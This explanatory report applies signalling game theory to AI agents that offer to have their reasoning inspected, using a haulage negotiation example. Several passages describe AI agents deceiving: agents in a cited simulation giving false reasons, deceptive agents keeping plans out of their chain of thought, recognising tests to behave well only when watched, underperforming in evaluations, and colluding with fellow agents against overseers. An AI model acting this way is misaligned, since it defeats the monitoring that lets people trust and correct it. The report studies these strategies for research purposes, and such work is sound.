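# Voluntary legibility of an AI agent as a costly signal of cooperative intent

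## What an agent shows when it pays to be inspectable

Voluntary legibility is an AI agent's choice to let others examine how it reaches its decisions, at some disadvantage to itself. Legibility is how well an observer can tell from an agent's reasoning, activations, weights or code what it will do and why. The choice matters to people who study cooperation between AI systems because an agent gives up nothing by making a promise, while running slower or less well is a real sacrifice. An observer can learn from that sacrifice only if agents with bad intentions would not make it.

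Suppose a haulage firm and a warehouse each use a software agent to negotiate over dock space for the winter. The haulier's agent offers to write out its full reasoning before every message and let the warehouse's agent read it. Each message then takes a minute instead of five seconds, and the haulier loses a few bookings to faster rivals during the longer talks. The warehouse must decide whether the offer is a reason to hold the space without a deposit.

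Agents in roughly this position do mislead each other. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which personal agents divide up tasks for four employees. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employee refuses to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment, and the agent chairing the discussion presses them for reasons. Of 135 agents that pursued this preference, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, though nobody had told them to deceive. Forty-one made claims that their own information contradicted, and 20 of those 41 admitted this beforehand in their chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. A counterpart with the right to read that text could have caught those 20, unless the agents wrote differently when they knew it would be read. The counterpart would also have learned about the harassment, which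 the employee had shared in confidence.

### Two types of agent, and why talk fails

In the standard analysis of the haulier's offer, its agent is either cooperative, and will keep to the joint arrangement once the other side trusts it, or deceptive, and wants that trust in order to exploit it. The observer, which may be a human, an institution or another agent, does not know which type it faces. It inspects the agent and then decides whether to trust it.

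This simplifies a good deal. The agents in the simulated company lied on behalf of an employee with a serious grievance, which is different from plotting to exploit a partner, so a false sentence in an agent's reasoning does not establish its type. The model also assumes that the agent's intent is fixed before the offer, but an agent that decides later has no type yet for the observer to discover.

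The haulier's agent cannot earn trust simply by announcing that it means well. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) formally defines a message as cheap talk when the players' preferences do not depend directly on it. Cheap talk can carry information if different types want different responses. Here both types want to be trusted, so both will send whatever message earns trust, and the observer should ignore it. Sobel also cites the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that cheap talk about intentions may lack credibility even in a game where one stable outcome is better for both players.

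*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an action can credibly convey information when talk cannot. An employer cannot tell before hiring whether a worker's productivity is 1 or 2. Workers can buy education, which does not raise their output in this example. Reaching level $y$ costs the less productive worker $y$ and the more productive worker $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to workers who have reached some level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker stays uneducated if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive worker studies if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $1 < y^* < 2$. At $y^* = 1.5$, the less productive worker would net 0.5 by studying and the more productive worker would net 1.25, while either would get 1 without studying. Only the more productive workers study, as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to revise that expectation.

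When Spence's signalling model is applied to an AI agent, legibility takes the place of education and trust takes the place of the wage. Spence's model requires education to cost the productive worker less, but it is not obvious that legibility costs the cooperative agent less, since a minute per message costs both types the same. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes two ways a signal can still separate the types: they can bear different costs for the same benefit, or get different benefits for the same cost. A deceptive agent might bear a higher cost because it has to work harder to keep its plan out of readable text, or it might expect a smaller benefit because inspection could expose it. In general, the signal must satisfy the single-crossing condition, which means it must cost less, relative to what it earns, for the type the observer wants to identify.

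### Three stable outcomes

In an equilibrium, each party's behaviour is its best reply to the others' behaviour, and the observer's beliefs fit what it sees. In a separating equilibrium, cooperative and deceptive agents choose differently, so the choice reveals the agent's type. For example, if every cooperative haulage agent offers the slow mode and no deceptive one does, the warehouse can act on the offer alone.

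In a pooling equilibrium both types make the same choice, so the choice reveals nothing about type. Agents can pool on being open as well as on staying closed. In Spence's example, suppose half the workers are of each type, and the employer pays the average productivity, 1.5, to educated workers and 1 to the rest. As long as $y^*$ is below 0.5, everybody studies and the employer learns nothing, but a worker who dropped out would be worse off. A custom that all negotiating agents must show their reasoning could persist in the same way, burdening every agent without helping observers judge intent.

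In a semi-separating equilibrium, one type sometimes imitates the other, so the choice reveals only some information about an agent's type. Take 100 agents, half of each type. If all 50 cooperative agents and 10 of the deceptive ones open their reasoning, an open agent is cooperative with probability 50/60, or about 83%, up from 50% before the offer. How much trust the offer earns depends on how easy it is to imitate. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example with a professor who can write strong letters for typical students as well as for strong ones. When a strong letter costs the professor 4, the reader considers the letter with probability 2/3. When an AI assistant cuts the cost to 1, that probability falls to 1/6, and the professor ends up worse off because they cannot commit to not using the assistant.

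Spence also shows that separation can leave everybody worse off. With equal numbers of each type and no signalling, all workers would earn 1.5, which is more than either the 1 or the 1.25 above. A cooperative agent may therefore accept the burden of being readable and still wish that no agent had the option. Signalling also requires that suitable amounts of the signal be available. If workers can buy only one or three units of education, one unit fails to distinguish the types and three cost too much. An agent that can only be fully closed or fully open could have the same problem.

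### What an agent can open, and at what price

"Inspection" covers several quite different kinds of access.

| What the agent opens | What the observer gets | What the agent or its owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The text the model writes before it answers or acts | Speed and longer outputs; any secret the reasoning mentions |
| Activations | The numbers inside the network while it runs | Computing power and storage for logging; privacy of whatever the network is processing |
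| Weights | The numbers fixed by training, from which the observer can run a copy | Control over the copy; the observer can rehearse the negotiation against it |
| Code | The program around the model, with its instructions, tools and rules | Bargaining tactics and limits; security, if the code has gaps |
| Training record | The data, rewards and tests that produced the model | Trade secrets; a history of past failures |

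An agent that makes itself legible gives up some performance, speed or compute, which is the capability cost $k$. It also gives up secrecy and bargaining position, and that loss may fall on someone other than the agent. In the warehouse case, the slow mode loses the haulier bookings, but the text could do more harm by revealing the highest price the haulier would pay. An honest agent has as much reason to hide that price as a dishonest one.

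Inspecting an agent may also be costly for the observer. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other but bears a cost for doing so. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that AI systems are in principle completely inspectable, because running one can produce a perfect log of every internal state. But if nobody can interpret the log, it is costly and does little to make the agent legible.

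### The offer and what the inspection finds

The agent's offer to let the warehouse read its reasoning is evidence about the agent, and the reasoning itself provides more. It is easy to confuse what the warehouse learns from the offer with what it learns from the reasoning.

An inspection can be informative whether or not the agent agreed to it, just as a customs officer who opens a crate learns what is in it with or without the shipper's consent. An agent's offer to be inspected is informative only if cooperative and deceptive agents have different reasons to make it. The most natural difference is that the inspection might expose the deceptive agent. If the observer cannot understand what the agent discloses, a deceptive agent can make the offer without that risk.

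Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Reading code can make cooperation possible. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and two CliqueBots are in equilibrium because a player who switches to any other program meets defection and does worse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) weakens the assumption of full access by giving each program only a belief about the other, which may fit several programs at once. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player likes, the pure equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes of the ordinary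 game, however detailed the beliefs are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

In the haulier's case, if a bargain-keeping agent and a bargain-breaking one would produce the same readable text, the findings are useless, and the bargain-breaking agent can offer inspection without fear of exposure. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of behavioural testing, which deters opportunism only if the agent cannot tell the sample inputs from real ones.

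The offer can also be informative without any findings from inspection. An agent that intends to trade for years can recover the cost of the slow mode over many deals, while one that intends to take a single load of goods and vanish can recover it only from that load. But one load can be worth more than years of honest business, and then the deceptive agent is more willing to pay. Whether the offer suggests honest or deceptive intent therefore depends on how much the observer is about to put at risk.

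A clean transcript shows that an agent can reason without scheming, but the observer still cannot rule out that it schemes elsewhere. A musical example in Sobel illustrates the same limit. A pianist can prove that she plays at least as well as her performance, but not that she plays no better, since she may have held back.

### Whose choice it is

Current agents often have no choice about whether others can inspect them, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Spence calls characteristics a person can alter, such as education, "signals" and those a person cannot alter, such as age, "indices". For a model, the visibility of its chain of thought is usually an index. Two of the nine models that Taraz and colleagues tested in their main experiment do not expose their raw reasoning, so an agent running on one of them cannot offer it to a counterpart, however cooperative the agent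 may be. The researchers could read the reasoning of the other seven, and all 107 agents with false or misleading reasons ran on those seven. Those agents were readable because of the models they ran on, so their readability was not evidence of good faith.

The training record is a mixed case because nobody can alter what happened in training, much as Spence says of a police record, but someone still chooses whether to publish the record. That choice is nearly always the developer's.

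A developer that pays to make its agent legible gives evidence about itself. It may expect inspection to go well, or it may want customers who insist on access. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also treats developers as senders, and includes the adoption of ethical principles among their deliberate signals. The payment is some evidence about the agent too, since a developer that takes care over legibility may have taken care over other things. But a sincere developer can be wrong about what its training produced.

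Training makes the attribution harder still. If a developer rewards a model every time it agrees to inspection, the model may keep agreeing whatever its other goals. Both types then agree, producing a pooling outcome that no agent calculated. Instructions can have a similar effect. Taraz and colleagues varied one part of the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task, while keeping the models and the secret the same. With no mention of confidentiality, 71% of the agents on the seven readable models disclosed their employee's wish to avoid Bob. With a general confidentiality instruction 29% did, and with a strong and specific one 1% did. An observer who took openness in that setting for a trait of the agent would have been mistaken, because it depended on the operator's instructions.

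For the choice to count as the agent's own, the closed mode must have been available when the agent chose the open one, and being open must set back something the agent is pursuing. Most importantly, the choice must depend on the agent's aims, so that the same agent would have been less likely to offer openness if it planned to exploit the observer. This last condition can be tested, and Taraz and colleagues used a suitable design to study a different question. They gave an agent a movable 4 p.m. appointment that clashed with a meeting with Bob. When its employee wanted to avoid Bob, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cited the appointment as a fixed obstacle in 8 of 10 runs. In control runs without that motive, agents usually asked to move the appointment.

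To test voluntary legibility, researchers could give some copies of an agent an aim that inspection would frustrate, then compare how often these copies and the others offer to be inspected. If both groups offer equally often, an offer is no evidence of whether an agent has that aim. The agent need not think of itself as signalling for this to apply, and Spence says the same of people who acquire an education.

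What an agent's legibility shows also depends on who can read it. In the alignment applications Duclaux and colleagues consider, one AI agent checks another on behalf of humans, so cooperation between the two is collusion. In their experiments, more transparency between the programs produced more cooperation. An agent that opens itself to a fellow agent but not to its overseers may well be showing cooperative intent towards that agent rather than towards the overseers.

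### Where the idea comes from

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä notes that AI systems built by large-scale training may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Early systems of this kind would be poor at making credible commitments, however capable they were otherwise. Leskelä suggests that if they expected transparency to bring gains from trade or another competitive advantage, they would have a reason to rebuild themselves in a more readable form, and their successors could then make strong commitments.

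An agent that redesigns itself in this way comes closer to meeting the conditions for making its own choice than any current product does. But Leskelä presents the redesign as a way to gain commitment ability, which is the ability to give others a model of the agent's future behaviour that matches the agent's own model. The benefit comes from what others can read afterwards, and the agent's willingness to accept the burdens of the redesign is not used as evidence.

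She doubts much of it. Designing a model to be understandable constrains its other capabilities, and although some interpretability researchers think the constraint is mild for ordinary prediction tasks, she suspects this would not hold well for general intelligence under competition. Full access to a system may also bring little understanding of it. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons and still cannot explain most of what it does. An agent could also tamper with its surroundings before it allows inspection. She does conclude that legibility suits cooperation better than threats, because the other side has to work to check an agent's intentions. A trading partner has a reason to do that work, while the target of a threat has a strong reason to avoid it.

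Discussions of AI borrow the term "costly signals" from international relations. A 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists investment in more interpretable AI models among the costly signals open to governments and companies, and classes it as a cost that the sender can offset over time. These signals convey the intentions of institutions rather than of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that mutual transparency between agents is a promising way to establish trust but has yet to find practical applications.

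## Working out when accepted inspection separates cooperative agents from deceptive ones

Whether a deceptive agent in the haulier's place would also offer to be inspected depends on how much it wants trust, how often inspection would catch it, and how hard hiding would be. The game below is this report's own illustration of how these quantities combine, and its numbers are invented. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use models about the size of this game to study AI testing, and they warn against drawing conclusions about reality from results that hold only in a model.

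An agent knows its own type and chooses whether to be legible. If it stays illegible, the observer does not trust it and its payoff is 0. If it becomes legible, it incurs the capability cost $k$ and is inspected. The observer trusts every agent that passes and turns away every agent the inspection flags. A flagged agent also loses $L$, which could be a bond it has posted or business with partners who hear about the flag. We assume for now that the observer acts on every flag, although it will sometimes have reasons not to.

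| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| $b_C$ | What a cooperative agent gains from trust | 10 |
| $b_D$ | What a deceptive agent gains from trust | 15 |
| $k$ | Capability cost of being legible | 3 |
| $L$ | Loss from a flag | 20 |
| $f$ | False-alarm rate: chance that inspection flags a cooperative agent | 0.02 |
| $d$ | Detection rate: chance that inspection flags a deceptive agent | 0.5 |
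| $m$ | Concealment cost, which only a deceptive agent pays | 0 |

The types separate if opening is worthwhile for the cooperative agent and not for the deceptive one:

$$(1-f)b_C - fL - k \ge 0$$

$$(1-d)b_D - dL - k - m \le 0$$

The left-hand side of each line is an agent's expected payoff from opening itself to inspection. It equals the chance of passing times the value of trust, minus the expected loss from a flag, minus what the agent gives up at the outset.

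### Why the capability cost fails on its own

Suppose nobody can understand what a legible agent discloses. Then $f$ and $d$ are both 0, and a deceptive agent has no need to put effort into concealment. The two conditions reduce to $b_D \le k \le b_C$. If the deceptive agent values trust at 15 and the cooperative agent values it at 10, no value of $k$ satisfies both. At $k=3$ both types would open themselves to inspection. At $k=12$ the cooperative agent would lose 2 by opening, while the deceptive agent would still gain 3 if the observer trusted it. A warehouse that treated openness as a good sign at such a high $k$ would then attract only deceptive agents.

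Making inspection more burdensome doesn't help, because the cooperative agent always drops out first. This is somewhat worse than the corresponding case in Spence's job market model. Spence notes that if both groups of workers faced the same cost of education, education could survive as a job requirement but could never convey useful information. Those workers want the wage equally, whereas here the deceptive agent wants trust more than the cooperative one does, so it will tolerate more inspection to get it.

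If the stolen load were worth only 2, a deceptive agent would stay closed at $k=3$, while a cooperative agent with $b_C=10$ would open. But an exploiter usually gets most of what an honest partner gets from trust, plus whatever it can take, so $b_D > b_C$ seems the safer assumption.

### How much detection is enough

Now let the inspection work moderately well, with the values in the table. The cooperative agent expects

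$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 20 - 3 = 6.4,$$

and the deceptive agent expects

$$0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 20 - 3 = -5.5.$$

Cooperative agents open, deceptive agents stay closed, and the observer is right to trust the agents that pass. The inspection misses half of the deceptive agents that face it, and this is still enough, because the risk of a flag keeps them from applying. Solving the deceptive agent's condition for $d$ gives the lowest detection rate that does the job:

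$$d^* = \frac{b_D - k - m}{b_D + L} = \frac{12}{35} \approx 0.34.$$

Raising either $k$ or $L$ lowers this threshold, but raising $k$ reduces the cooperative agent's payoff much more. Doubling $k$ from 3 to 6 lowers $d^*$ to 0.26 and cuts that payoff from 6.4 to 3.4. Doubling $L$ from 20 to 40 lowers $d^*$ to 0.22 and cuts the payoff only to 6.0. The deceptive agent runs a 50% risk of losing $L$, against 2% for the cooperative agent, so a heavier penalty falls mostly on the deceptive agent, whereas a higher $k$ reduces both types' payoffs equally. The sacrifice $k$, which makes the haulier's offer look generous, is therefore a poor way to tell the types apart.

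The cooperative agent keeps accepting inspection until the false-alarm rate $f$ reaches $7/30$, or about 23%, so separation can survive some false alarms. An observer with a weak detector can therefore flag somewhat more agents, if doing so catches enough of the deceptive ones.

### When the deceptive agent can buy a lower detection rate

The calculation so far treats $d$ as a fixed property of the inspection. A deceptive agent has every reason to change it. Suppose that by paying $m=2$ it can bring $d$ down from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps by learning to keep its plan out of the text it writes. Imitation then pays

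$$0.9 \times 15 - 0.1 \times 20 - 3 - 2 = 6.5,$$

which is slightly more than the cooperative agent earns honestly. The deceptive agent would pay as much as 8.5 for this reduction before it preferred to stay closed. An observer who measured $d=0.5$ on agents that made no attempt to hide would expect separation and get universal imitation.

How far such an agent can lower $d$ depends on what information it has about the inspection. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, then uses it 10,000 times if it wrote no vulnerable code in the tests. The company starts with a 50% belief that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote vulnerable code at a fixed rate of 1% per task, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the assistant can recognise a test, it can behave perfectly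 until the tests are over, so the odds after a clean record are still 50:50.

A misaligned assistant that cannot tell tests from real work has to pick one rate of sabotage for both. If it gets nothing from writing secure code, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then has about a 37% chance of surviving testing, and if it survives, it introduces about 10 vulnerabilities afterwards. The detection rate of about 63% understates the protection, because the assistant expects to place fewer than four vulnerabilities in all, while one that could recognise the tests would place 10,000. In terms of the haulage game, this agent gives up most of $b_D$ by hiding, which an observer who looked only for an up-front payment $m$ would overlook.

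More tests do not always help. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that sometimes finds decisive proof of whether it is being tested or deployed. If such proof turns up often in deployment, the assistant can cause harm only once it has proof that it is deployed, and behave well otherwise. It then passes every test, so $d$ is zero however many tests are run. A negotiating agent could do the same by keeping its reasoning clean until it sees that nobody is reading it. It could also limit itself to harm that the observer cannot recognise as harm, and then even a perfect record of its reasoning would not raise $d$.

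### What the observer should conclude from a pass

So far the observer has trusted every agent that passes inspection, which can be a mistake when some of them are imitators. Suppose 70% of agents are cooperative, and the observer gains 5 from trusting a cooperative agent and loses 15 from trusting a deceptive one. Trusting an agent that is cooperative with probability $p$ is worthwhile if $5p \ge 15(1-p)$, which means $p \ge 0.75$. Knowing only the 70% rate, the observer would not trust an agent, which is why an illegible agent gets 0.

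Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, give a general model for weighing an offer together with an inspection: a receiver first updates on the sender's message and then on a detector that sometimes misses deception and sometimes raises a false alarm. With $d=0.5$ and no concealment, the decision to open takes the probability that the haulier's agent is cooperative from 70% to 100%, and the pass adds nothing. If every deceptive agent imitates at $d=0.1$, the decision to open adds nothing and a pass barely helps:

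$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.98}{0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.72.$$

That is below 0.75, so the observer should trust none of the agents that pass. But deceptive agents would then stop imitating, and all the agents that pass would be cooperative. The observer would trust them again, and imitation would again yield 6.5. The equilibrium in which cooperative agents still open is semi-separating, meaning that some deceptive agents imitate and the observer trusts some of the agents that pass.

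Two conditions fix the rates. The observer must be indifferent about trusting an agent that passes, so if a share $q$ of deceptive agents imitate,

$$\frac{0.686}{0.686 + 0.27q} = 0.75, \qquad q \approx 0.85.$$

The deceptive agent must be indifferent about imitating, so if the observer trusts a share $t$ of passes,

$$0.9 \times 15t - 0.1 \times 20 - 3 - 2 = 0, \qquad t \approx 0.52.$$

This can describe behaviour without anyone choosing at random. There might be many warehouses, about half of which accept a pass as good enough.

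The cooperative agent still opens itself to inspection, but its payoff falls from 6.4 to about 1.7. In a population of 1,000 agents, 700 of them cooperative, the inspection passes 686 cooperative agents and about 229 of the 254 deceptive agents that imitate them. The observer trusts 52% of the agents that pass in each group, or roughly 356 cooperative agents and 119 deceptive ones. It gains about 1,780 from the cooperative agents and loses about 1,780 to the deceptive ones, so it does no better than if it had inspected nothing and trusted nobody. Under full separation it would have gained 3,430.

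The observer cannot judge how easy concealment has become by counting imitators. If $m$ falls from 2 to 0 while $d$ stays at 0.1, the share of deceptive agents that imitate remains at 85%, because it depends on the observer's stakes and the error rates. But the observer now accepts only 37% of passes, and the cooperative agent's payoff drops to 0.2. Similarly, in the recommendation-letter example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, making letters easier to write leaves the professor's mixing probability at 1/2 and reduces only the reader's attention. The first visible sign that deception has become easier may therefore be honest agents complaining that observers often reject them even after they pass inspection.

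An observer that could bind itself in advance would do better. Suppose the warehouse publicly commits to accepting exactly half of the agents that pass inspection, chosen at random. A deceptive agent then expects to lose 0.25 by imitating, so it stays away. The cooperative agent expects 1.5, slightly less than before, and the observer gains about 1.7 per agent it deals with, up from zero. The promise is hard to keep because once only cooperative agents apply, the warehouse loses money on every one it rejects.

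The outcome also depends on the starting belief. If 74% of agents were cooperative, passing inspection would raise the probability that an agent is cooperative to just above 75%, even if every deceptive agent imitated the cooperative ones. The observer would trust every agent that passed, so both types would open themselves to inspection, and that choice would carry no information about an agent's type. Deceptive agents would receive 6.5 each and cooperative agents 6.4.

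Pawlick and colleagues never get full separation in their game, however good the detector is. Their senders want the receiver to guess wrong whichever type they are. A network defender, for example, wants attackers to mistake real machines for decoys and decoys for real machines. Separation is possible here only because a cooperative haulage agent wants the warehouse to guess right about it. One of their results still offers a hint about detectors. If the receiver cares equally about both kinds of mistake, detectors that lean towards catching deception encourage honest messages, while detectors that lean towards avoiding false alarms encourage false ones.

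In the haulage game, stricter inspection can also help cooperative agents over some range, despite causing more false alarms. With concealment at $m=2$, inspection needs a detection rate of about 0.29 to deter imitation. If a stricter reading of the transcripts raised the detection rate $d$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and the false alarm rate $f$ from 0.02 to 0.04, deceptive agents would lose 0.5 by imitating. Cooperative agents would expect 5.8, compared with the 1.7 they get when imitators are present.

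### The single-crossing condition

All of these cases can be compared by asking how likely trust must be, after a pass, before each type finds it worthwhile to open. For each type this is the expected cost of opening divided by what the agent would expect to gain if the observer trusted every pass:

$$r_C = \frac{k + fL}{(1-f)b_C}, \qquad r_D = \frac{k + m + dL}{(1-d)b_D}.$$

In these terms, the single-crossing condition is $r_C < r_D$. If the observer trusts every pass, full separation also requires $r_C \le 1 \le r_D$.

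| Case | $r_C$ | $r_D$ | Result when 70% of agents are cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection, $k=3$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | Condition fails; everybody stays closed |
| $d=0.5$, $m=0$ | 0.35 | 1.73 | Full separation is possible |
| $d=0.1$, $m=2$ | 0.35 | 0.52 | Partial separation at best |
| Free and perfect concealment, $d=f=0.02$, $m=0$ | 0.35 | 0.23 | Condition fails; everybody stays closed |

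When the condition fails, any chance of trust high enough to make cooperative agents accept inspection makes all the deceptive ones accept it too. The observer then has no reason to extend that trust, and cooperative agents have no reason to accept inspection.

The single-crossing condition gets its name from a graph with the signal on one axis and the reward on the other. An indifference curve joins the combinations that an agent likes equally well. Sobel explains that under this condition, the curves of any two types cross at most once. If one type is indifferent between a small signal and a larger one that earns more, the type above it strictly prefers the larger signal.

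To see this in the haulage game, let the agent choose how legible to be, from $l=0$ to $l=1$. It might open its reasoning on only some messages, or keep more or less detailed logs. Let the capability cost be $k=6l$ and the detection rate $d=l$. Assume no concealment, and fix $f$ at 0.02 for any agent that opens at all. The first example is then the case $l=0.5$. To make up for a 0.1 increase in $l$, a cooperative agent needs its chance of being trusted to rise by about 6 percentage points. A deceptive agent needs a rise of at least 17 points, because the extra legibility increases its risk of exposure as well as its capability cost. The deceptive agent's indifference curve is therefore steeper everywhere, so it can cross the cooperative agent's curve only once.

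A deceptive agent that earns trust at level $l$ whenever it passes expects $15(1-l) - 20l - 6l = 15 - 41l$. Separation therefore needs $l$ to be at least $15/41$, or about 0.37. At that level the deceptive agent is indifferent, and the cooperative agent earns about 7.2. The cooperative agent would earn 6.4 at $l=0.5$ and 3.4 if it were completely legible. All of these levels can separate the types, because cooperative agents will supply the legibility the observer insists on, even at $l=0.8$. Requiring more than $15/41$ doesn't improve the observer's sorting.

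Sobel gives a general method for finding the separating outcome that requires the least signalling. The least trustworthy type chooses what it would choose if everyone knew its type, which here means staying closed. Each type above it picks its favourite signal among those that the type just below would not want to copy. The method also shows that in standard signalling games every type but the lowest must give up some payoff solely to avoid being mistaken for the type below it. Even at the lowest level of inspection that separates the types, the cooperative agent gets 7.2, but an observer that could see its type directly would give it 10.

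The linear relation between $l$ and $d$ is an optimistic assumption for the observer. If a fuller transcript doesn't make a deceptive agent easier to catch, each extra unit of legibility adds the same burden for both types, and the deceptive agent has more to gain by accepting it. The condition for separating the two types therefore depends on how legibility affects detection.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, find a similar dividing line for evaluations. In their model, a human designer doesn't know how capable or how biased an AI is. The AI can hide a capability during evaluation but cannot fake one it lacks, and it then chooses an action. The human wants the action to match the true state of affairs, while a biased AI wants it to be $b$ higher. The human can limit the damage only by capping the actions the AI may take. For an AI with capability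 $c$, the ideal cap is the smaller of $c$ and $1-b$.

In one of their examples, more capable AIs are less biased, with $b = 0.5 - 0.4c$. The ideal cap is 0.8 for an AI of capability 0.8 and 0.9 for an AI of capability 1. The stronger AI has no reason to pass for the weaker one, which cannot pass for the stronger, so the human does as well as if it had known everything from the start. In another example, bias rises with capability, with $b = 0.4c - 0.1$. The ideal cap is 0.78 for an AI of capability 0.78 but 0.7 for an AI of capability 1, so the stronger AI would underperform in the evaluation to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that the human then cannot do better than setting the same cap for every AI, which makes the evaluation pointless.

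For voluntary legibility, this suggests asking whether the agents most inclined to deceive are also the best at hiding it. If skill at concealment were unrelated to intent, or greater among well-intentioned agents, an inspection could keep most deceptive agents away. If the inclination to deceive and the skill to hide it both increase as agents become more capable, $r_D$ falls for the agents the observer has most reason to fear, and the same inspection that worked on weaker agents may fail on stronger ones. The parallel is loose, since the designer in their model can commit to its rules beforehand and the evidence concerns capability rather than intent.

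### Why everybody might stay closed anyway

Agents may all stay closed even when the numbers favour opening. In the first example, with $d=0.5$ and no concealment, the warehouse doesn't trust closed agents, because 70% is not enough. If by custom no negotiating agent had ever shown its reasoning, the warehouse would have no past cases by which to judge one that volunteered. It might suspect that only an agent with a trick for beating inspections would make such an odd offer.

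Off-path beliefs, which are beliefs about moves that nobody makes in equilibrium, can keep every agent closed here without being extreme. If the warehouse puts the chance that a volunteer is cooperative at less than about 60%, a pass will not raise that chance to 75%. The volunteer then gets no trust and loses 3.4 on average, so cooperative agents stay closed and the warehouse never sees evidence against its suspicion. Spence describes the same situation among employers, whose beliefs about an education level that nobody chooses persist because no data contradict them.

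Game theorists have looked for ways to rule out such beliefs as unreasonable. The best known is the intuitive criterion, from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). According to a course handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails the criterion if some type would strictly gain from an unexpected move if the other players recognized its type, and no other type could strictly gain from that move whatever the other players believed.

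The outcome in which every agent stays closed fails this test when $d=0.5$. A cooperative agent would earn 6.4 by opening if the warehouse recognised it as cooperative, while a deceptive agent would lose 5.5 by opening even if the warehouse trusted every passed inspection. A volunteer can therefore argue that a deceptive agent would have no reason to make the offer, and the warehouse should accept that argument.

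This reasoning rests on strong assumptions. The warehouse has to know $d$, $L$ and $b_D$ well enough to be sure that a deceptive agent could not profit, and the volunteer has to know that the warehouse knows this. The argument fails with concealment at $m=2$, because a deceptive agent would then make 6.5 if the warehouse believed it. In that case, the intuitive criterion does not rule out the outcome in which every agent stays closed.

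A stricter test called D1 does rule out this outcome. Under D1, the observer attributes a surprising move entirely to the type that would make it under the widest range of responses. A cooperative agent gains from opening itself to inspection if the chance of trust after a pass exceeds 35%, while a deceptive agent needs more than 52%, so the observer concludes that any volunteer must be cooperative. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo, 2011) presents economic examples in which the intuitive criterion eliminates nothing but D1 narrows the possibilities. D1 looks like reckless advice for a warehouse, though, because if the warehouse took every volunteer to be cooperative and trusted every pass, every deceptive agent would volunteer.

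A milder rule, which Sobel calls "divinity", seems more sensible here. It only forbids the observer from lowering the relative probability of the type with more to gain from the surprising move. The warehouse must then believe that a volunteer is at least 70% likely to be cooperative. At $d=0.5$, a pass raises this minimum to 82%, which is enough for trust, so cooperative agents start to open. At $d=0.1$, a pass raises it only to 72%, and all agents may reasonably stay closed.

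The observer may not need any rule if it has experience. Game theory slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list other ways to choose between equilibria, including adding noise to the signals so that each one sometimes appears, and deriving the meaning of unusual signals from how players learn. If a few agents of each type were legible by accident because of the products they run on, the warehouse in the haulage game would find that about 82% of such agents that pass are cooperative when $d=0.5$, or 72% when $d=0.1$. Divinity gives the same figures, but here the warehouse has observed them. A custom of staying closed would end under the better inspection ($d=0.5$) but continue under the worse one ($d=0.1$).

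This kind of argument also affects how much legibility an observer can demand when agents choose their own level. Suppose warehouses trust only agents at $l=0.8$, where a cooperative agent earns 4.6. A cooperative agent could instead offer $l=0.5$ and point out that it would earn 6.4 if trusted, while a deceptive agent would gain nothing from the same offer even if fully trusted. The same objection applies to any required level above $15/41$. In *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, Eső and Schummer (2008) prove more generally that, in a broad class of signalling games, only the separating outcome in which senders give up the least payoff is safe from deviations that unambiguously identify who is making them.

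Sobel points to an awkward feature of that outcome: cooperative agents lose the same amount however rare deceptive agents are. If one agent in a thousand is deceptive, the lowest separating level is still $15/41$, and each of the 999 cooperative agents still gives up 2.8 to distinguish itself from the one. In the haulage game, cooperative agents can avoid this loss because a warehouse that is 99.9% sure of an agent will trust it without inspection. The cooperative agent then gets its full 10, and no unexpected move could earn it more. But this depends on trust being all or nothing. If the warehouse set its deposit according to how sure it was, each cooperative agent could still gain a little by proving itself, and would again have a reason to open itself to inspection.

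## Checking which kind of cost the agent bears

In the haulage game, the capability cost does little to separate the two types of agent because both bear it in full whatever they do afterwards. The loss from a flag separates them better because it falls mostly on agents with something to hide. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies signaling costs more generally by whether the sender incurs them now or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

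| Cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Form of legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Retraining in an architecture others can read |
| Installment | Later | None | Running permanently in a slower, readable mode |
| Reducible | Now | The sender wins some of the cost back | Paying for inspection tools that earn their cost back only through cooperation |
| Tied-hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Accepting a penalty if caught cheating |

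The political scientist James Fearon distinguished sunk costs from tied-hands costs in 1997, and scholars of international relations mostly worked with those two. Quek later added the other two by filling in the rest of the grid.
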